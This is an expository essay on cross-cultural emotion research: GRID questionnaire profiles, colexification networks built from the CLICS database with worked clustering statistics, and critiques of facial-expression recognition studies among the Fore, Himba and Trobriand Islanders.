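Power ranks above arousal here, although many psychologists use only valence and arousal. In *The GRID meets the Wheel*, Scherer, Shuman and colleagues (2013) suggest that arousal mostly separates emotions within a family, such as irritation and rage, while power separates whole families. They also warn against treating arousal as a measure of intensity, because intense sadness often involves very little arousal.

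Novelty looks less secure because it explains so little, and it might be a by-product of the features on the questionnaire. But *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* cites several GRID studies that found novelty, as well as an experiment that found it without using features. Participants in that experiment only judged how similar pairs of emotion words were, from a set of 85. *Surprise in the GRID* (Soriano, Fontaine and Scherer, 2015) adds that novelty separates emotions within a family as well as setting surprise apart. This makes sense because a bang in the night and next week's exam can both frighten someone, but only the bang is sudden.

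These results are evidence against a two-dimensional account of what emotion words mean, but much weaker evidence against Russell's theory. Russell used two dimensions only for core affect, which is one part of an episode of fear, so he could expect the word "fear" to carry information about control and surprise.

### How far the languages agree

In *The global meaning structure of the emotion domain*, Fontaine and Scherer tested whether a word could be identified from its profile alone. They had 816 profiles, one for each of 24 terms in 34 samples. A statistical procedure matched 82.1 percent of the profiles to the correct term, compared with about 4 percent for random guessing. So a word for fear in one language, such as Polish, usually has a profile more like other languages' words for fear than like their words for shame or anger. In *Meaning structure of emotion terms*, Scherer and Fontaine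 conclude that people share the profiles of major emotion words within and across cultures.

The procedure assigned about 146 profiles to the wrong term. Some of these words may be poor translations, and others may differ in meaning because the cultures differ. Others may be close in meaning to another term, as "joy" is to "happiness" in English. The overall percentage doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to look at which terms the procedure confused.

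Fontaine and Scherer also grouped the terms by similarity. They found four large clusters, for joy, sadness, fear and anger, and two small ones, for surprise and compassion. All but compassion are on Ekman's main list of emotions. Disgust is also on that list but did not form its own cluster. With only 24 terms, the clusters depend heavily on which words the researchers included. A questionnaire with six words for disgust might well have produced a disgust cluster.

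### Comparing two profiles

Suppose Korean and English speakers rate six features for *pukkŭrŏpta* and "ashamed", from 1 (very unlikely) to 9 (very likely). The ratings here are invented.

| Component | Feature | "ashamed" | *pukkŭrŏpta* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | has broken their own standards | 8 | 4 |
| Appraisal | is the centre of attention | 5 | 7 |
| Bodily reaction | blushes | 7 | 7 |
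| Expression | smiles | 1 | 4 |
| Action tendency | wants to hide | 8 | 7 |
| Feeling | feels powerful | 1 | 1 |

Both profiles have a mean of 5. To find the correlation, we subtract 5 from every rating, multiply the two results for each feature, and add up the products. We then divide by a number that depends on how widely each profile varies:

r = Σ(x − 5)(y − 5) / √(Σ(x − 5)² × Σ(y − 5)²) = 27 / √(54 × 30) ≈ 0.67

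Broken standards contribute (8 − 5) × (4 − 5) = −3, the only negative product. Without that feature, the correlation would rise to 0.87. Dropping "smiles" instead would raise it only to 0.70, because smiling is below average in both profiles. So most of the mismatch in this example arises because an ashamed person has usually broken their own standards, while someone who is *pukkŭrŏpta* may just be shy.

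A correlation of 0.67 means little on its own, because words for unpleasant emotions share many features, such as feeling bad and not smiling much. Even "ashamed" and "afraid" would correlate to some extent. A researcher would need to check whether *pukkŭrŏpta* is closer to "ashamed" than to "shy", "embarrassed" and "afraid".

The average of 4 for broken standards could also come from two different patterns of ratings. Most Korean raters may have chosen 3, 4 or 5. Or half of them may have thought of a child hiding behind a parent's leg and chosen 1, while the other half thought of an adult caught lying and chose 7. The second pattern would suggest that the word has two senses. The first would not rule this out, since a rater who thought of both cases might choose 4 as a compromise. Giving raters a sentence that contains the word would help, but the GRID presents words without context, which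 Soriano regards as its most important limitation. She describes the profiles as averaged default meanings, which researchers can use as a baseline for studying words in context.

### Differences between languages

The Dutch word *schaamte*, the subject of a chapter in the volume by Fontaine and colleagues, is rather like *pukkŭrŏpta*. It covers both shame and embarrassment. A GRID comparison of *schaamte* with English "shame" could therefore show a milder emotion in Dutch because the Dutch raters were also thinking of embarrassments such as forgetting a name. That result would not mean that Dutch people feel less shame. A fairer comparison would also include English "embarrassment".

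Languages may also differ in which dimensions matter most. Galati and colleagues studied this in 2008 with six languages descended from Latin. Native speakers picked typical emotion words from dictionaries of their own language, and other speakers judged how similar the words were. *The dimensions of emotional meaning in modern Greek* (Testa, Triantafyllopoulou and Galati, 2016) summarises the results and adds Greek. Valence had the most weight in all six original languages, between .75 and .85. Power came second in Italian, French, Catalan and Castilian Spanish, with weights of .43 to .53. In Portuguese and Romanian, arousal was more important than power.

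The difference between Italian and Portuguese may be real, but its cause is unknown. Galati and colleagues suggested that the languages spoken nearest to Rome had kept a Latin habit of rational thought, which made people attend more to control than to bodily activation. This is hard to accept because the weights come from only eight words that had close equivalents in every language, and six languages are too few to support a theory about distance from Rome. Power also ranks above arousal in the pooled GRID data, which include many languages with no Latin ancestry.

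### What the questionnaire may miss

The main objection to the GRID, raised by Testa and colleagues, is that the researchers chose the 24 terms and translated them from English. Wierzbicka makes the same objection to much of psychology. The questionnaire can show how the Japanese word for "pride" differs from the English one, but it doesn't cover *amae* unless someone adds it. Researchers can add such words, and one chapter of the 2013 volume examines Russian *toska*. But the main results on agreement between languages apply to words that already had English counterparts. A sample drawn from all emotion words would probably show less agreement.

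Testa and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting from Greek. Three judges collected 367 candidate words from a Greek dictionary, and further rounds of selection reduced these to 33. Another 30 people judged how similar the words were. Valence, arousal and power appeared again, with power at least as important as arousal. These three dimensions don't seem to result from translation, since neither the Greek words nor the words in the Latin-derived languages came from an English list. But neither study needed a fourth dimension for novelty, so the evidence for that dimension is weaker.

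Researchers can use the GRID to check the word pairings that representational similarity analysis assumes, but only if the features themselves mean the same thing in both languages. Soriano acknowledges that the features may reflect some cultural or linguistic bias, and that Wierzbicka's semantic primes should be less prone to it. A feature such as "felt good" is close to a prime, but "felt in control" is not. A fixed list also limits what researchers can discover. If it has no item about presuming on someone's indulgence, *amae* could look like ordinary affection. Ethnographers and linguists who study words in use are more likely to notice what a list leaves out.

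Wierzbicka also objects to asking ordinary speakers what words mean. According to Soriano, Wierzbicka compares this to expecting untrained patients to diagnose their own illnesses. Soriano replies that people may be unable to define a word but can still answer specific questions about it. Wierzbicka's comparison supports this reply, because doctors ask patients where it hurts even though they would never ask them for the diagnosis.

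Most of the samples consisted of students. In *Affective Robotics*, the average age was 21.5 for the British participants and 23.2 for the Poles, and most were women. Students in different countries may resemble each other more than their grandparents do, because many read English and watch the same films, so these samples could exaggerate the agreement between languages. The questionnaire ran online, which made it harder to use with groups who had little experience of such tests. One team had to adapt it for speakers of Setswana in South Africa.

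Even a perfect profile would describe an emotion concept rather than an emotion episode. In *From meaning to experience*, Fontaine, Veirman and Groenvynck asked adults to report their most intense emotional episode of the day, label it with three words of their own, and rate it on 137 GRID features. The average profiles of the 95 most common labels gave very similar dimensions, so the dimensions also fit how people describe events in their own lives. But people may fill in details from what they know about the word. For example, someone who has just written "anger" may report a pounding heart because they associate it with anger.

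Physical measurements could help to check this. *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling* (2023) combined participants' ratings of 119 film events on 32 features with brain scans and two measures of bodily activity. A similar study with Korean and English speakers could show whether they differ in their bodily reactions to the same embarrassing scene, or only in how they rate it.

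## Networks of emotion concepts that share a word

The GRID needs participants who can complete a long questionnaire, and the 2013 project covered only 23 languages. Linguists have word lists for thousands of languages, including some with only a few thousand speakers. A word list shows when a language has one word for two concepts, though it doesn't describe anyone's feelings.

Persian speakers use *ænduh* for both grief and regret, and speakers of Sirkhi, a dialect of Dargwa in Dagestan, use *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Linguists call this colexification. As Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data*, the term covers words with quite different histories. German *böse* has two related senses, "angry" and "evil". Vietnamese *xanh* has one broad meaning that includes both blue and green. English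 "ear" is two words that came to sound alike, one for a part of the head and one for a part of a corn plant. Linguists can therefore record that Korean *pukkŭrŏpta* colexifies shyness and shame without first deciding whether it has one sense or two.

*From Text to Thought* recommends measuring how close two concepts are by how often languages colexify them, meaning that they use a single word for both. If many unrelated languages do this for the same two concepts, it is unlikely to be an accident.

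### Building a network

Suppose that a language family has three languages, with these invented words for six emotions:

| | grief | regret | anxiety | fear | anger | hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | *tolu* | *tolu* | *misa* | *misa* | *kep* | *kep* |
| Language B | *sabu* | *sabu* | *neri* | *neri* | *hod* | *lim* |
| Language C | *dovi* | *pal* | *dovi* | *zun* | *rek* | *rek* |

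To turn the table into a network, we draw a point for each emotion and link any two that share a word. The weight of a link is the number of languages in which the two emotions share a word. Grief–regret, anxiety–fear and anger–hate each have a weight of 2, and grief–anxiety has a weight of 1.

Next we look for clusters, groups of emotions with more links among themselves than we would expect by chance. A common measure of this is modularity:

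modularity = share of link weight inside clusters − share expected by chance

The expected share is the share of the weight that would fall inside clusters if the links were random but each emotion kept its total weight. With the emotions divided into the three pairs, 6/7 of the weight is inside clusters, compared with an expected 0.34, so the modularity is 0.52. Merging grief, regret, anxiety and fear into one cluster would put all the weight inside clusters, but it would also raise the expected share to 0.59. The modularity would then fall to 0.41, so the three pairs are the better division.

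Now suppose that a second family has only two clusters, one of grief, regret and anxiety and the other of fear, anger and hate. The adjusted Rand index measures how far two such divisions agree. It counts the pairs of emotions that both families put together:

index = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both families. If *a* of the N pairs are together in the first family and *b* in the second, then E = *ab*/N is the number of shared pairs expected by chance, and M = (*a* + *b*)/2 is the maximum used for scaling. Here N is 15, *a* is 3 and *b* is 6, so E is 1.2 and M is 4.5. Only grief–regret and anger–hate are together in both families, so S is 2. The index is (S − E)/(M − E) = 0.8/3.3, or about 0.24.

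An index of 1 means the clusters are identical, 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less than that. The index is quite strict. Our two families both group grief with regret and anger with hate, but they differ on anxiety and fear, which is enough to lower the index to 0.24.

### Emotion and colour in 20 language families

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to 2,474 languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*. They used the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications (CLICS), which combines word lists that linguists have collected. A program searches each language's list for word forms that appear under two concepts. The data covered 2,439 concepts, 24 of them emotion concepts. Most of the 24 were familiar emotions such as anger, shame and pity, but they also included "bad"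 and "want", which many psychologists would not call emotions.

The researchers also used random walks to include indirect links. In the first invented family, a walk that starts at regret can only go to grief, and from there it has a one-in-three chance of moving to anxiety. Regret and anxiety therefore count as somewhat related, although none of the three languages has one word for both.

They built a network for each of 20 language families and compared the families' clusters in all 190 pairs. Emotions without any links can make the index misleadingly low, so they also calculated an average for only the pairs whose clusters agreed more than chance would predict. For emotion, 57 pairs passed this test. They then did the same for colour concepts.

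| Average adjusted Rand index | Emotion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Only comparisons that agree more than chance predicts | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Overall agreement on emotion was barely above chance. The 0.22 figure is higher partly because the filter removes the comparisons with the least agreement.

The language families differed in which emotions they linked. Anxiety was close to fear in Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese. Anger was related to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but to hate, "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian languages. Some Austronesian languages also use one word for pity and love. The Ifaluk word *fago* combines similar meanings, and Lutz's fieldwork makes it more likely that such links reflect how people think.

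CLICS and the GRID measure different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the GRID's, in which a statistical procedure could match 82 percent of word profiles to the right term. Persian and English speakers could agree closely about the causes and feelings of grief even though Persian has one word where English has two. The GRID also sampled mostly students, while CLICS includes many small languages that psychologists rarely study.

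Jackson and colleagues next asked which properties of emotions best predict the clusters. They had 200 online participants rate the emotions, and five neutral concepts such as "ordinary" and "impartial", on six dimensions. They then removed one dimension at a time from a statistical model to see how much worse it predicted the clusters. One family had too few clusters for this analysis. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the remaining 19 families, and activation, their term for arousal, in the other six. On average, removing valence worsened the model's score by about 324 points and removing activation by 209. Removing any of the other four dimensions (dominance, certainty, sociality, and approach or avoidance) changed the score by no more than 36.

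This fits Russell's view that valence and arousal are common to everyone. But dominance is close to what GRID researchers call power, which came second in their data, ahead of arousal. Part of the difference may come from the neutral concepts, since Jackson and colleagues tested how well each dimension separated clusters of emotions from them. Almost any emotion is more pleasant, more unpleasant or more aroused than "ordinary", so this test favored valence and arousal. Power is more useful for separating anger from fear. The result is therefore good evidence that valence and arousal matter in many language families, but weaker evidence that power does not.

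### One concept or two?

In a commentary on the study, *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, Majid (2019) finds the variation hard to dispute but questions how the researchers treat concepts. They assume that grief and regret are separate concepts, which each language names with one word or two. Persian speakers, who use *ænduh* for both, might instead have a single concept that covers them. Majid compares this to languages with one word for green and blue, whose speakers may have a single colour concept, "grue". The network can't show whether *ænduh* names one concept or two, just as a dictionary couldn't show this for *pukkŭrŏpta*.

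The concepts, which come from Concepticon, a catalogue of meanings that linguists use in word lists, also have English labels. Rubehn and List (2025), in *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings*, point out that its compilers define the concepts independently of any language, even though the labels are usually in English. This works well for "water", but less well for emotions. A linguist on Ifaluk who asked for the words for "pity" and "love" could write down *fago* both times. The network would then link pity and love but have no point for *fago* itself. Majid thinks the true variation may be even greater than the study found, and omissions like this are a good reason to agree.

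The method also misses partial matches between words. German *Schadenfreude* contains *Freude*, "joy", but CLICS would not link the two concepts because the whole words differ. Rubehn and List found that adding partial matches improved predictions of people's judgments of how similar concepts are.

### Accidental links and missing words

Some links are accidents, like the two meanings of "ear", so researchers often keep only colexifications found in at least three language families. In the newest version of the database, only about 4 percent of linked concept pairs meet this threshold. The network in *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) has 103,124 pairs, and Tjuka and colleagues count 3,986 that meet it.

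*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) gives some support to the rule. In a machine-translation model, the average cosine similarity was 0.29 for pairs of concepts that no language in CLICS colexified, 0.30 for pairs colexified in one language family, 0.37 for pairs colexified in three or more, and 0.44 for pairs colexified in five or more.

However, the rule is much less useful for comparing families, because a link found in only one family may reflect a real difference between cultures. The low similarity of such pairs doesn't prove that they are accidents either, because an average over many languages would hardly change if only Austronesian speakers saw pity and love as close. Counting the languages that have a link helps a little more, since an accident in one language adds little weight unless related languages inherited it.

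Missing words are a more serious problem. CLICS 3, released in 2020, was supposed to include only languages with words for at least 250 concepts, but its editors checked the length of the concept list behind each dataset instead of the number of words recorded for each language. Tjuka and colleagues found that only 1,674 of the 3,156 language varieties met the 250-concept standard. Jackson and colleagues used a dataset between the second and third versions in size, which probably also included many languages with short word lists.

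If a second invented family has the same three pairs as the first, the index is 1. If the second family's word lists omit the words for regret and fear, grief and anxiety lose their partners and the index falls to 0.44, even though the languages haven't changed.

Jackson and colleagues' best reply to concerns about short lists and careless labels is their comparison with colour. They took the colour words from the same database, so these problems should have reduced agreement on colour as well. The difference between colour and emotion also remained when they compared equal numbers of concepts. In their supplement, they argue that other technical problems are unlikely to explain the variation.

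I think the colour comparison is helpful but not decisive, because short word lists probably omit emotions more often than colours. *Patterns of Persistence and Diffusibility across the World's Languages* (Chen and Bjerva, 2024) reproduces a standard 100-word list for comparing languages, which includes black, white, red, green and yellow, but not fear, anger or shame. A fairer comparison would use concepts that appear in word lists about as often as emotions do.

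Colour may also be unusually uniform across languages. *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* found that most colexifications of body parts occur in only one or two language families. Russian speakers use *ruka* for both the arm and the hand, though they have the same anatomy as everyone else. Emotion colexifications could similarly differ without any difference in the emotions. Jackson and colleagues describe differences in emotional experience only as an "intriguing possibility", and Majid also separates how people conceptualise emotions from how they experience them.

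### Do linked words feel alike?

If colexification reflects how similar concepts seem, linked words should at least have similar valence and arousal. Researchers tested this in 2021 by predicting English speakers' ratings of a word from the ratings of its neighbours in a network. For example, grief might share a word with regret in two languages and with anxiety in one. If regret has a valence of 0.2 and anxiety 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, grief's predicted valence is (2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3)/3, or about 0.23.

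The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at about .7 for valence, arousal and dominance in one large set, and at about .5 to .75 in another. Networks with randomly chosen neighbours gave correlations close to zero, so colexification carries information about the emotional meaning of words. But these networks combined many languages, so the result doesn't show whether a link found in only one language family reflects how its speakers feel.

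"Proud" was one of the largest errors. English speakers gave it a valence of 0.91, but the network predicted 0.22 because its neighbours included "arrogant" and "pretentious". English speakers may see pride more favourably than speakers of other languages do. Such a difference would matter for the 2019 study, which gave each emotion the same ratings in every language family. Ratings are available for only 20 of the 24 concepts, according to Concepticon's *Concept list Jackson 2019 24*. If speakers of some Austronesian languages find pity more pleasant than the online participants did, the study used the wrong valence for them. But errors like this would usually make valence a worse predictor, so they can't easily explain why it did so well.

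In 2023, researchers looked for hubs, the emotion concepts that a random walker would reach most often after many steps. The four hubs they found were "good", "want", "bad" and "love". None is on Ekman's list of basic emotions, but the first three are among Wierzbicka's semantic primes. The same four stood out when they examined the Austronesian and Indo-European languages separately.

However, these hubs may not be central to emotion. After many steps, a walker's chance of being at a concept depends only on the total weight of that concept's links, including links to concepts unrelated to emotion. "Good" could be a hub because many languages use one word for both "good" and "beautiful", and because almost every word list includes "good".

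### Neighbours and relatives

Geographically closer language families had more similar emotion clusters. The correlation between distance and the similarity index was −.26 across all 190 pairs and −.29 among the 57 filtered pairs, so distance accounts for only about 7 or 8 percent of the variation in similarity. The 190 pairs come from just 20 families, so they are not 190 independent observations.

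Jackson and colleagues take the correlation as support for constructionism, since people who learn emotion concepts from each other should share them. But basic emotion theorists also accept that people learn what words mean from those around them. They would also expect the correlation if only the vocabulary spreads and the emotions stay the same.

Majid points out that neighbouring languages can have similar words because they borrowed them, as English borrowed *Schadenfreude*, or because they inherited them, as English "rue" and German *Reue* ("remorse") come from the same Germanic word. English and German belong to the same family, which means linguists can show that they have a common ancestor. Jackson and colleagues compared different families, so inheritance of this kind can't easily explain the correlation. Contact between neighbours is a better explanation, unless the families share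 ancestors too distant for linguists to identify.

Majid also suggests a third explanation, which is the way linguists collect the words. Linguists often work in one region and may use the same widely spoken language to ask for words in several local ones. If that language has one word for both grief and regret, their lists may make the local languages look more alike than they are.

Chen and Bjerva studied contact and descent using a different source, Bible translations in about 1,300 languages. Similarities in colexification mostly followed common descent, and contact added very little once they controlled for descent. Unlike Jackson and colleagues, they included pairs of languages from the same family, where descent should matter most. Their result therefore does little to explain why separate families spoken near each other have similar emotion clusters.

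### CLICS 4

Tjuka and colleagues released CLICS 4 in 2025 to correct several problems with the earlier versions.

| | CLICS 3 | CLICS 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 30 | 95 |
| Language varieties | 3,156 | 3,432 |
| Language families | 200 | 247 |
| Concepts | 2,906 | 1,730 |
| Average number of families with a word for each concept | 61 | 92 |
| Colexifications in at least three families | 4,228 | 3,986 |

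They started with the 1,800 concepts that appear most often in word lists, then kept only language varieties with words for at least 180 of them. This time they checked each variety separately. They also recorded whether each colexification is present, absent or unknown in a language, which should make it much easier to tell a real difference between languages from a gap in the data.

CLICS 4 also takes 85 broad entries found in some word lists, such as "blue or green", and splits them into narrower concepts that it links together. CLICS 3 treated "blue or green" as one concept, so it missed the colexification in Vietnamese *xanh*. The change makes the data more consistent, but it moves further from Majid's suggestion that a broad word may express one concept. It could also change the results for colour, since the earlier networks probably missed some links between blue and green.

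Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 emotion analysis with CLICS 4. The results could well change, because CLICS 4 lacks nearly a third (1,354) of the colexifications that CLICS 3 found in at least three language families. It may also exclude some of the 24 emotion concepts because they have too few entries.

An appendix to Chen and Bjerva's study comes closest to a new test. They calculated the adjusted Rand index for the five families with the most languages, using the Bible translations and most of the same emotion concepts. Every value was above 0.5, compared with an average of 0.09 in the 2019 study. But translations of one book may make languages look more alike than they are in ordinary speech, especially if translators keep close to the original wording. Chen and Bjerva also included every concept that shared a word with an emotion, so their clusters covered far more than the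 24 concepts in the earlier study.

The ranking of the word sets by agreement is more informative than the agreement values. Language families agreed less on emotion concepts than on basic vocabulary such as "water" and "hand", as Jackson and colleagues' comparison with colour would suggest. But they agreed more on emotion concepts than on a random selection of words from the Bible. That selection is an odd baseline because it included names such as Zippor and Adoniram. Even so, emotion concepts may vary more than colours without being unusually variable for words in general.

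## Recognising emotion in faces across cultures

Word lists can show that two languages group fear differently, but not whether their speakers see fear in the same faces. To test this, psychologists since the 1960s have shown people in many countries photographs of posed expressions. Basic emotion theory predicts that people everywhere will link the same faces to the same few emotions. But most people in these studies had seen foreign films or magazines and could have learned the expressions from them, so researchers also looked for people who had not seen any.

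### The Fore of New Guinea

Paul Ekman went to Papua New Guinea in 1967 to work with the South Fore. Ekman (1999) recalls in *Facial Expressions* that most of them had met few or no outsiders and had never seen a photograph or film.

In one early test, researchers asked Fore participants to choose an emotion word for each face. According to the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, only about half chose "fear" for the frightened faces. Of those who answered in the Fore language, 56 percent called the sad faces angry.

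Ekman and Friesen (1971), in *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion*, replaced the words with stories. A translator read a story aloud, and the participant pointed to the matching face. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. The adults' results depended on which other faces were on offer:

| Story | Adults choosing the predicted face |
|---|---|
| Friends have come, and he is happy | 86–100% |
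| He is angry, or about to fight | 82–87% |
| His child has died, and he feels very sad | 69–87% |
| He is looking at something he dislikes, or that smells bad | 77–89% |
| He is looking at something new and unexpected | 65–71% |
| He is alone and afraid of a wild pig (no surprised face on offer) | 64–87% |
| The same pig story, with a surprised face on offer | 28–52% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so most of these figures are impressive. The exception is fear when the choices included a surprised face. In one such set, where the third face was smiling, 48 percent chose the frightened face, which is about what people would score if they ruled out the smile and guessed between the other two.

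The children chose the predicted face 76 to 100 percent of the time. The textbook chapter suggests that they did better than the adults, but the children chose between two photographs, so a guess would be right half the time. They also never had to choose between a frightened and a surprised face for the pig story.

Ekman also asked some of the Fore to show how their faces would look if they were in the stories. Americans who watched the recordings could identify the emotions, again except for fear and surprise.

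The anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch doubted these findings and repeated the experiment with the Dani of West Irian, who were even more isolated. They got nearly the same results as the original study. Ekman reports that the Dani did not have words for all six emotions. If so, this study comes close to the test he thought Levy should have run in Tahiti, and it suggests that people can match a face to a situation without having a word for the emotion.

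### The case against forced choice

Most studies in literate countries used a forced-choice task, in which people choose one emotion word for a face from a short list. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) call this a standard format, and by Ekman's count researchers had used it in 21 countries by the 1990s. A majority chose the predicted word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18.

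James Russell argued in 1994 that the format produced much of this agreement. Suppose 100 people see a scowling face and describe it in their own words. They then see it again with a list of six words: happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust and anger.

| Own description | People | Of these, how many choose "anger" from the list |
|---|---|---|
| frustration | 35 | 33 |
| anger | 25 | 25 |
| concentration | 20 | 12 |
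| disgust | 10 | 0 |
| puzzlement | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

Agreement on anger rises from 25 to 72 percent without anyone seeing the face differently, because people who saw frustration chose "anger" as the closest word available. Russell found something similar with a photograph meant to show anger. A majority called it contempt, disgust or frustration, depending on which words were on the list. When the list included both "anger" and "frustration", only about one person in eight chose "anger".

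Ekman replied that people would have disagreed with each other if the words had nothing to do with the faces. That is true, but someone who sees frustration could sensibly choose "anger" from the list. The list can therefore exaggerate agreement even if its words are relevant to the faces.

Ekman's better evidence comes from studies in which people described the faces in their own words. People in Britain, France, Greece, the United States and Malaysia gave words similar to those on the lists. Russell and two colleagues showed photographs of six emotions to Canadians, Greeks and Japanese, and the most common answer was the predicted one in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the frightened face, which Japanese participants most often called surprised. But the most common answer may come from well under half of the participants. Researchers must also decide whether a word such as "annoyed" counts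 as anger, and Ekman acknowledges that the researchers in two of the main studies explained little about how they did this.

Another remedy is to let participants answer that none of the terms is correct. *The forced choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions* reports that agreement stayed above chance with this option. Participants used it for an unfamiliar expression, which suggests that they did not simply pick the nearest word every time. But chance is only about 14 percent on a list of seven answers, so above-chance agreement isn't necessarily strong.

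Critics also objected that the faces were posed. One leading researcher, Carroll Izard, had selected photographs for cross-cultural work by keeping those that American students agreed about. Ekman and his colleagues therefore used a hidden camera to film Japanese and American students watching films of surgery and accidents. When the students were alone, the two groups moved their faces in very similar ways at the same points in the films. When a scientist in a white coat sat with them, the Japanese students hid negative expressions behind smiles more than the American students did. Ekman attributes the difference to "display rules", a culture's norms about who may show which emotion to whom.

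This experiment gives better evidence of how people actually move their faces than photographs do, though it covers only two industrialised countries. The psychologist Alan Fridlund objected that it does not prove that the two groups felt the same emotions. Ekman never analysed the students' own reports of their feelings, because he expected display rules to influence those too. He relied instead on earlier research in which such films produced the same physiological response in both countries.

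### Sorting faces without words

The stories in the Fore study raise a similar problem to the word lists, because several name the emotion and all suggest what to look for. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) tested how much such hints matter to Himba herders in two remote villages in Namibia and to visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same emotion. The photographs showed six African Americans, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted freely, while the others heard the names of the six categories before and during the task.

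Gendron and colleagues analysed results from 54 Himba participants. When sorting faces freely, the Himba tended to put smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but they mixed scowling, pouting and nose-wrinkling faces. The American participants also separated scowling faces, but they mixed sadness with disgust until they heard emotion words, so their free sorting did not produce the six expected groups either. Hearing the words did not lead the Himba to form the six groups.

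The Americans also used more emotion words to describe their piles, an average of 4.5 each compared with 0.8 for the Himba. The Himba more often described actions, such as laughing or looking at something. This difference may reflect only how the Himba usually talk about faces, since someone who called a pile "laughing" could still have noticed that the people in it were happy.

The emotion words had a fairly small effect on the simplest measure, how consistently people grouped faces showing the same emotion. Across both groups, consistency was 54 percent without the words and 59 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The Himba and the Americans differed more, at 50 and 67 percent. The study therefore supports the claim that the two groups see Western poses differently more than it supports the claim that words cause the difference. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge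 that they don't know whether the Himba make these faces in everyday life.

The Himba may have put smiling and wide-eyed faces in separate piles because they recognised happiness and fear, or because they judged only valence and arousal. The smiling faces were the only pleasant ones and the wide-eyed faces were the most aroused, so valence and arousal would have been enough to separate both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to include other pleasant faces and other highly aroused ones, such as surprised faces.

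### A frightened face that means a threat

Fear and anger are a harder test, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) studied how adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea interpret a gasping face, with wide eyes and an open mouth. Western participants usually see this face as frightened.

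In the first study, 36 adolescents matched emotion words in Kilivila, the local language, to six photographs of faces or a card that meant "none of these". All 36 chose the smile for happiness, and 53 percent chose the pout for sadness. For anger, 56 percent chose the gasping face and only 6 percent the scowl. Another 36 adolescents matched the same faces to social messages, and 69 percent chose the gasping face for "back off or I will attack you".

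In the second study, 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards of similar age saw four photographs of a man and pointed to the one in which they thought he was about to start a fight. Of the Trobrianders, 78 percent chose the gasping face and 16 percent the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47 percent). In another paper, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern elsewhere in the islands using a different matching task.

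Ekman had written that a clear case against universality would be an expression that most people in one country judged as anger and most in another judged as fear, and that nobody had found one in the literate countries. The Trobriand result is close to such a case, though the adolescents were given a word and chose a face, not the reverse. The gasping face was also their most common choice for fear, at 39 percent, so they did not entirely reject the usual reading. Crivelli and colleagues suggest that the Kilivila emotion words may be broad, but this does not explain the result of the fight task, which used no emotion word.

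When Fore adults heard the story about someone angry or about to fight, 87 percent chose the angry face over a frightened and a sad one, whereas the Trobrianders chose the frightened face for a very similar situation. The two peoples may have different threat displays. Crivelli and colleagues mention the wide eyes of Māori war dances as a related case. However, the second Trobriand study used photographs of only one man, and the Fore comparison included only 31 adults. Researchers could test both peoples with the same large set of faces.

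*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also reports little evidence of universal recognition, from two studies in Tanzania. The literature as a whole is more mixed than the recent field studies suggest. *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), which combined results from many earlier studies, found that people recognised emotions across cultures at rates better than chance. They did better with faces from their own national, ethnic or regional group, and this advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

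### The faces people expect

Researchers can work out which facial movements people associate with each emotion, instead of choosing the photographs in advance. Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2012) did this in *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal*, using a computer to generate thousands of animated faces with random combinations of muscle movements. Fifteen Western and fifteen East Asian observers assigned each animation to one of six emotions, or to none, and rated the emotion's intensity. If an observer tended to choose "anger" when the brows came down, the researchers included lowered brows in their model of what that observer saw as an angry face.

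The Western observers' models formed six fairly distinct groups, one for each emotion. The East Asian observers' models overlapped more, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. Early eye movements were also more important for showing intensity in the East Asian models. Since the animations were random, the choice of American poses can't explain this difference.

But the researchers still chose the six emotion words. Less distinct models might mean that East Asian observers expect more varied faces for anger, or that these six categories suit them less well. Jack and colleagues suggested that the list may leave out emotions that are more central in East Asia, such as shame, pride and guilt. The study also had only 30 observers, too few to show how much people vary within either region.

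### What people's faces do

Recognition studies measure what viewers see in a face, which may differ from what the person in the photograph felt. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence on both in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also show anger in many other ways, and they scowl when confused or concentrating.

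A facial expression can be linked to an emotion and still be a poor guide to what someone feels. Suppose that people scowl in 30 of 100 angry episodes and in 90 of 900 other episodes. Scowling is then three times as common in anger, at 30 percent against 10 percent. But only 30 of the 120 scowls come from angry people, so someone who read every scowl as anger would be wrong three times out of four.

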